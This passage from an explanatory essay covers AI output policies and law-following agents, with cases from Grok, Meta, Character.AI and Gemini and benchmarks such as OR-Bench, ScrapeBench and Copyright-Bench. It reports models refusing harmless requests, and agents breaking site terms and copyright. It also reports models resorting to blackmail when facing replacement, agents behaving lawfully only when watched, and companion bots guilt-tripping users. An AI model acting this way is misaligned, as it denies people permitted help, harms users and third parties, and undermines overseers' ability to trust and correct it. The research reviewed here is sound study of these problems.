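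X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced two further measures in mid-January. Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. X would also block users from generating such images of real people in countries where they were illegal. Because the second measure follows local law, it does not protect an American woman whose colleague uses Grok to put her in a bikini. The first measure does, and xAI could have adopted it before launch.

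Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom investigated X, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act. The Commission examined whether X had assessed the risks before building Grok into the network, as the Act requires, so it could act without first deciding whether each picture was legal.

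Meta's problem was in the written policy itself. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. It allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also let them help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and let them make false claims about a living person if they added that the claims were untrue.

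American law permitted most of this. The racist argument is protected speech in the United States, though publishing it in Germany could violate the section of the Criminal Code that also covers Holocaust denial. No federal statute specifically prohibited a chatbot from flirting with a child in text that was not obscene. So a lawyer who asked only whether the passage was legal could have approved it, and Meta appears to have had nobody in the process who both considered more than legality and had the power to reject it.

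Meta confirmed the document was genuine and deleted the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. California then passed a companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026.

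### Liability without a specific ban

A developer can also be sued over output that no statute forbade. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in intense and sometimes sexual conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia relied mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

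Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

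This ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict. Another judge might well decide the speech question differently. Still, the ruling affects how developers should carry out the first step of an output policy, because a list of statutes leaves out the general duty to take reasonable care, and a jury may decide what that duty required only after someone has died. Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025.

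Age limits of this kind are becoming more detailed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update on how its models should handle relationships with teenagers. GuardML lists body image among the subjects OpenAI treats as higher-risk for teenagers.

### When the model refuses too much

A reasonable aim can produce absurd results, as Google found with Gemini in February 2024. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, so that a request for a footballer wouldn't always produce a white man. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range would be historically inaccurate, and Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google also admitted that the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. It stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and restored the feature about six months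 later, at first only for paying users.

Refusals of political requests have attracted the most systematic criticism. In 2024 Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a research and advocacy group at Vanderbilt University, compared the use policies of six chatbots with international human-rights standards. They found the rules on hate speech and misinformation vague and broader than those standards justify. They also gave the chatbots 140 prompts on controversial but lawful subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40 percent. The refusals were one-sided. For instance, the chatbots would not write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's tournaments, though most would write one in favour.

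The group repeated the exercise in 2025 and found fewer refusals. Its October report, *That Violates My Policies*, covered models from American, European and Chinese developers. xAI's Grok 4 was among the most willing to answer, and Alibaba's Qwen among the least. The group campaigns for free expression and chose the prompts itself, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal. The one-sided refusals are stronger evidence, because the two requests differ only in the opinion expressed.

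Grok's high score also shows why a developer shouldn't set one level of permissiveness for everything. A policy can allow a model to argue for an unpopular opinion and still forbid it from digitally undressing a stranger.

Cui and colleagues measured over-refusal on a larger scale in *OR-Bench* (2025). They had a language model rewrite toxic requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and used other models to filter out any that remained dangerous. This gave 80,000 prompts in ten categories, plus about 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Developers have since replaced those models, and the correlation may not hold for newer ones. But it suggests that many had become safer mainly by refusing more of everything, rather than by getting better at telling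 toxic requests from harmless ones.

### Counting both errors

An invented example shows how these errors add up. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests about extreme dieting, and 1 percent of them are dangerous because the person asking is ill and would follow the advice. The rest come from people such as worried parents, nurses, novelists, and patients whose doctors have put them on a very low-calorie diet. A filter refuses 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 5 percent of the others.

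The filter stops 9,000 of the 10,000 dangerous requests and misses 1,000. It also refuses 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about 85 percent of its 58,500 refusals are mistakes. This happens even though the filter isn't a bad one, because harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more wrongful refusals than correct ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does. If refusing a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and fully answering a dangerous one does *H* units, the total harm is 10,000*H* without the filter and 1,000*H* + 49,500 with it. The filter is therefore worth having if a dangerous answer is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, as it surely is when the advice could kill someone.

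Suppose the model gives a partial answer wherever it would have refused. It explains what starvation does to the heart, when a strict diet needs a doctor, and where to find help, but leaves out calorie targets, schedules and ways of hiding the diet from family. Assume that a harmless user loses only a fifth as much from a partial answer as from a refusal, and that a partial answer does someone who is ill a tenth of the harm a full answer would. The total is 1,900*H* + 9,900.

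| Response to flagged requests | Total cost if *H* = 1 | If *H* = 20 | If *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Partial answer | 11,800 | 47,900 | 199,900 |
| Refusal | 50,500 | 69,500 | 149,500 |

On these assumptions, the partial answer is the best response when *H* is between about 1.2 and 44. Above that, refusal is better, which is why a developer should refuse to give instructions for a nerve agent even though most people who ask are probably just curious. The calculation may also overstate the case for refusal, because it includes no harm from refusing someone who is ill. A person who gets a bare "no" may look for the same advice on a pro-anorexia forum, while a partial answer at least tells them where to get help.

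OpenAI has moved its training in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to keep its answers within the safety rules, whereas earlier models had mostly learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both good and bad uses, and it was also more helpful.

The best response also depends on who uses the product. If a business puts the same model in an app for people recovering from eating disorders, perhaps 10 percent of the million requests would be dangerous. The same filter would make 90,000 correct refusals and 45,000 mistaken ones, so only a third of its refusals would be mistakes. Refusal would be better than a partial answer once *H* passed 4, instead of 44. The developer should therefore let that business choose a stricter setting than the general chatbot uses,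 and should probably make it the default.

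## Judging whether obeying the law is enough for an AI agent

An output policy covers what a model writes, but an AI agent also browses websites, buys things, sends messages and runs software, often with nobody checking each step. Its developer can't list every harmful act in advance, so one option is to have the agent obey the law, a standard that already exists.

Researchers distinguish three standards. An intent-aligned system reliably does what the person or organization it serves intends. A value-aligned system does this within moral limits that they cannot override, and the developer usually chooses those limits. A law-following AI also does what they intend, but refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means.

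Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant. An intent-aligned agent would forge an eviction notice if the landlord wanted one. A law-following agent would refuse to forge anything, but would file a claim on the first day the law allowed, even if the tenant was in hospital. A value-aligned agent might refuse to file that day, depending on the limits its developer had set.

### The case for law over developers' values

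*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings should rigorously follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Its main concern is government use of AI agents. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but a government staffed by "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents that obey every order, would lose that check. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials.

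Intent-alignment cannot solve this problem, because some of the people giving orders have bad intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues object to value-alignment because developers, a small and unrepresentative group, would pick the values. Gemini's image errors convinced many critics that companies were building their own politics into their products. In a republic, elected legislators make the law and independent courts review it, which gives it more legitimacy than any other single source of values.

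Law also has practical advantages over ethics. People largely agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and cases, but they have no such agreement about the sources of ethics. Legal rules are usually clearer than moral maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what a rule means.

This is a good argument for preferring law to a developer's rule where both address the same question, but it has less force where there is no law. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that "many immoral actions are legal, often rightfully so", and they do not propose law as the only constraint. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey legal alignment, the research field that uses legal rules, methods and concepts to guide how AI systems behave, and call it a "lower bound" that is necessary but not sufficient. O'Keefe is a co-author of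 that survey, so the agreement is not independent. Still, even the leading advocates of law-following AI don't claim that obeying the law is enough, and how much to add to it remains an open question.

### Harms the law does not reach

Everything that is lawful but awful meets Kolt and colleagues' lower bound. An agent that only obeyed the law could help a customer abuse a journalist, as long as the abuse stopped short of a crime.

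One reply is that legislators often leave gaps in the law on purpose, to protect freedom. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a shared legal minimum would let developers and users build agents with more varied values. These arguments are persuasive for matters of taste and opinion, but less so when the harm falls on someone else. Distrust of officials and the difficulty of defining harm are reasons not to punish people for their speech, but a company punishes nobody when its agent declines to write abuse. But if a few companies supply most of the world's agents, their refusals start to work like laws, which is a reason to add few limits beyond those in the law.

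Lawful acts can also cause harm when an agent makes them possible at scale, because legislators wrote most laws for people, who act slowly and have limited time. For example, an agent could help thousands of people send a council slightly different objections to a housing development overnight. Each letter might be lawful, but together they could make the consultation useless. Another problem is that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

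Legislatures can amend these laws, though usually after the harm has begun. Kolt and colleagues suggest that holding agents to laws written for people might meanwhile slow the agents enough for humans to supervise them. That could work where the law requires an approval or a waiting period, but it would do nothing about the letters.

Human law can also be too strict for a machine that never breaks it. Legislators expect only partial enforcement, and courts sometimes excuse a breach that prevented something worse. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would obey it even with a dying passenger on board. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think an agent should sometimes be able to do something it predicts may be unlawful, but they don't settle when.

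### Loopholes

An agent can also obey the wording of a law and defeat its purpose. Greg Sadler and Nathan Sherburn use the term "legal zero-days" for undiscovered flaws in a legal system that someone could exploit to cause serious disruption. Their example is from Australia in 2017, when several members of parliament were found to be dual citizens and so ineligible under the constitution. Nobody planned that crisis, but an agent that could read every statute might deliberately search for similar flaws and find them.

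Kolt and colleagues answer that lawyers and judges already have methods for this. Courts consider a statute's purpose and avoid absurd readings, and professional rules forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims. Developers could train agents to reason the same way. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects that an agent has to use moral or social judgement to work out the spirit of a law, so law-following "collapses back into value alignment".

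Hernandez Delgado's argument goes a little too far. A judge who asks what a statute was for can work from the text, the legislative debates and earlier cases, and a higher court can correct the answer. A developer choosing its own values has none of these constraints. But Hernandez Delgado is right about the hardest cases, where the evidence doesn't settle the statute's purpose and the agent has to rely on some view of what is reasonable. Following the law leaves a developer with fewer moral choices to make for its agent, but it doesn't eliminate them.

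### When the law itself does harm

Some laws are unjust, and an agent that obeyed them perfectly would make them more effective. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, but they find other cases much harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with little political power. Letting agents choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. One proposal is to align agents with international human rights where domestic law violates those rights.

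If a law merely permits an injustice, an AI agent can usually decline to help without breaking any law, and a human has to do it instead. The conflict arises when a law requires the injustice, for example by compelling a company to hand over the names of dissidents. Even then, an agent that openly refuses is much easier to correct than one that secretly deletes the list, so developers can reasonably allow open refusal and forbid secret deletion.

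People in power can also change the law. Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that a law-following system's standard updates "automatically" as legislatures and courts revise the rules. This would also help a government that had captured its legislature, because its AI agents would accept each new power as soon as it became lawful. The American president can already issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government AI agent could refuse to follow such an interpretation.

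Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires it to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, according to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay. The constitution also states that laws may change in ways that make such concentration easier, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This is a sensible limit for an agent that might work for a government, but it lets a private company define illegitimate power. An essay in Lawfare criticises Anthropic for borrowing the authority of public law for what "remains a corporate product".

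### Whether agents obey the law now

Recent tests suggest that agents often break rules unless someone reminds them. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape, or automatically collect, the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. The table shows how often each agent refrained from scraping those sites.

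| Agent | Plain instruction | Links to the site's rules | Full rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
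| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

When told to "ignore the terms", Claude refused to scrape 99.7 percent of the sites that prohibited scraping, but it also refused to scrape 98.5 percent of the sites that had no prohibition. It was probably reacting to the instruction's wording without checking the terms.

Giving agents access to the rules did little to prevent violations. Given the links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 percent of the time, but still scraped most of the sites. When agents gave a reason for a violation, they usually said that robots.txt allowed scraping, and they disregarded the terms. Relying on robots.txt was a mistake because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms.

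The 180 human participants were more cautious, but they refused 39 percent of the permitted sites under the plain instruction. Having to decide whether to press a button for each site may have made them think about permission more than a bare order would.

Breaking a website's rules is not always illegal. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not stop a company from scraping public pages while logged out. ScrapeBench therefore measures something close to legal compliance.

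*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) examines a clearer legal question. In its tests, 11 models had to pick an image for a commercial web page, a piece of merchandise or a pitch deck, with 240 runs for each combination of task and prompt. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half were under copyright. The images looked alike, but each file's metadata gave its copyright status.

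With a neutral prompt, the models chose a copyrighted image in roughly 38 to 50 percent of runs. Random picks would do so half the time, so the models were barely taking copyright into account. In about 45 percent of the violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the metadata. A reminder to respect copyright cut violations to between 10 and 25 percent. Without a reminder, people chose a copyrighted image 36 percent of the time, about as often as the best models, but they almost never did so when reminded.

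When the user told the models not to worry about licences, the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse than under the neutral prompt, with violation rates of 52 to 67 percent. The proprietary models did better, perhaps because the mention of licences made them check.

All these models are now at least one generation old, and newer ones may do better. But the results fit an earlier finding, which Hernandez Delgado reports, that most of the eight models tested refused over 90 percent of requests to help violate the laws of war. Models seem good at refusing obviously illegal requests but much worse at noticing when an ordinary task has an illegal shortcut. Imperial and colleagues suggest that developers could put a standing legal reminder in every agent's instructions. If an agent relies on rules that a user pastes in, however, the user can paste in false ones.

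Hernandez Delgado raises a further problem, "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully only while it thinks someone is watching. In Anthropic's experiments with 16 models in simulated companies, models from every major developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not stop it.

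This is a serious reason to doubt test results, but it doesn't favour developers' values over law, because a model could fake ethical behaviour just as easily. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which checks whether agents follow the rules throughout a task, so that a compliant-looking result cannot hide a violation along the way. Even this test works only if the agent behaves the same way outside it, so someone has to keep checking after release.

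### A companion that makes an adult feel guilty for leaving

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, show how much the choice of standard matters. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 chatbot replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged a few messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including hinting at something the user would miss, implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

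More than a third of the replies used at least one of these tactics, although one app used none. In separate experiments with adults, manipulative goodbyes increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

Washington State has come closest to banning this behaviour. The text of its companion chatbot bill named simulated "distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to leave. But the National Law Review reports that the law's limits on manipulative engagement apply only when the user is a minor. California's companion law imposes disclosure, safety and reporting duties, and New York's requires measures against self-harm, but neither appears to stop a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty.

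EPIC (2026), a privacy group that drafted a model chatbot bill, lists unfair and deceptive practices, product liability and negligence among the general laws that already cover chatbots. Under US federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. One message that makes an adult feel guilty for leaving would probably not count as unfair if they can close the app, but a long campaign to keep a lonely person paying might. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

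Now suppose an adult types "I should go to bed", and the company wants longer conversations.

- An intent-aligned system that serves the company replies that it will be lonely. One that serves the user says good night. The standard decides nothing until someone specifies whose intentions count.
- A law-following system would say good night to a 15-year-old in Washington. With an adult, it would probably do what the company wants, because no law clearly forbids it.
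- A value-aligned system says good night if its developer has ruled out manipulation. It could still play a clingy character for an adult who had asked for one.

The value-aligned system gives the best result here, but only because its developer chose a good rule. Another developer might sincerely believe that lonely people benefit from longer conversations. A narrow rule against emotionally pressuring someone trying to end a conversation would be easy to write and hard to object to, and would mainly cost companies revenue. Legislators may eventually impose one, since American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

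### How to judge such a system

Someone who has to approve an agent, or decide whether a developer's standard is good enough, can work through five questions.

1. **Which laws does it follow?** The developer should specify the country or state as well as the subjects covered. For consumer protection, the user's location is usually the sensible choice. Laws against violence and fraud matter more than minor regulations, and general duties of care belong on the list too.
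2. **How strictly does it follow them?** An agent should refuse at a low probability of a grave crime and tolerate more doubt about a technical breach. One option that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss is for it to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a pardon. Tests should include plain instructions, pressure to break the law, and lawful tasks that it ought to complete.
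3. **What limits apply beyond the law?** Each should name a specific harm and explain why the law doesn't already deal with it. Limits are easiest to justify where the victim cannot avoid the harm, where an agent's speed or scale makes a lawful act dangerous, or where someone is using the law to entrench their own power.
4. **Who chose those limits?** If the developer chose them alone, it should at least publish them with its reasons. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the model specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, because a published policy may differ from them.
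5. **How can people contest them?** A user whose lawful request the agent refused needs an appeal to a human, and so does a third party whom the agent harmed. Courts should settle what the law means, but one judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.
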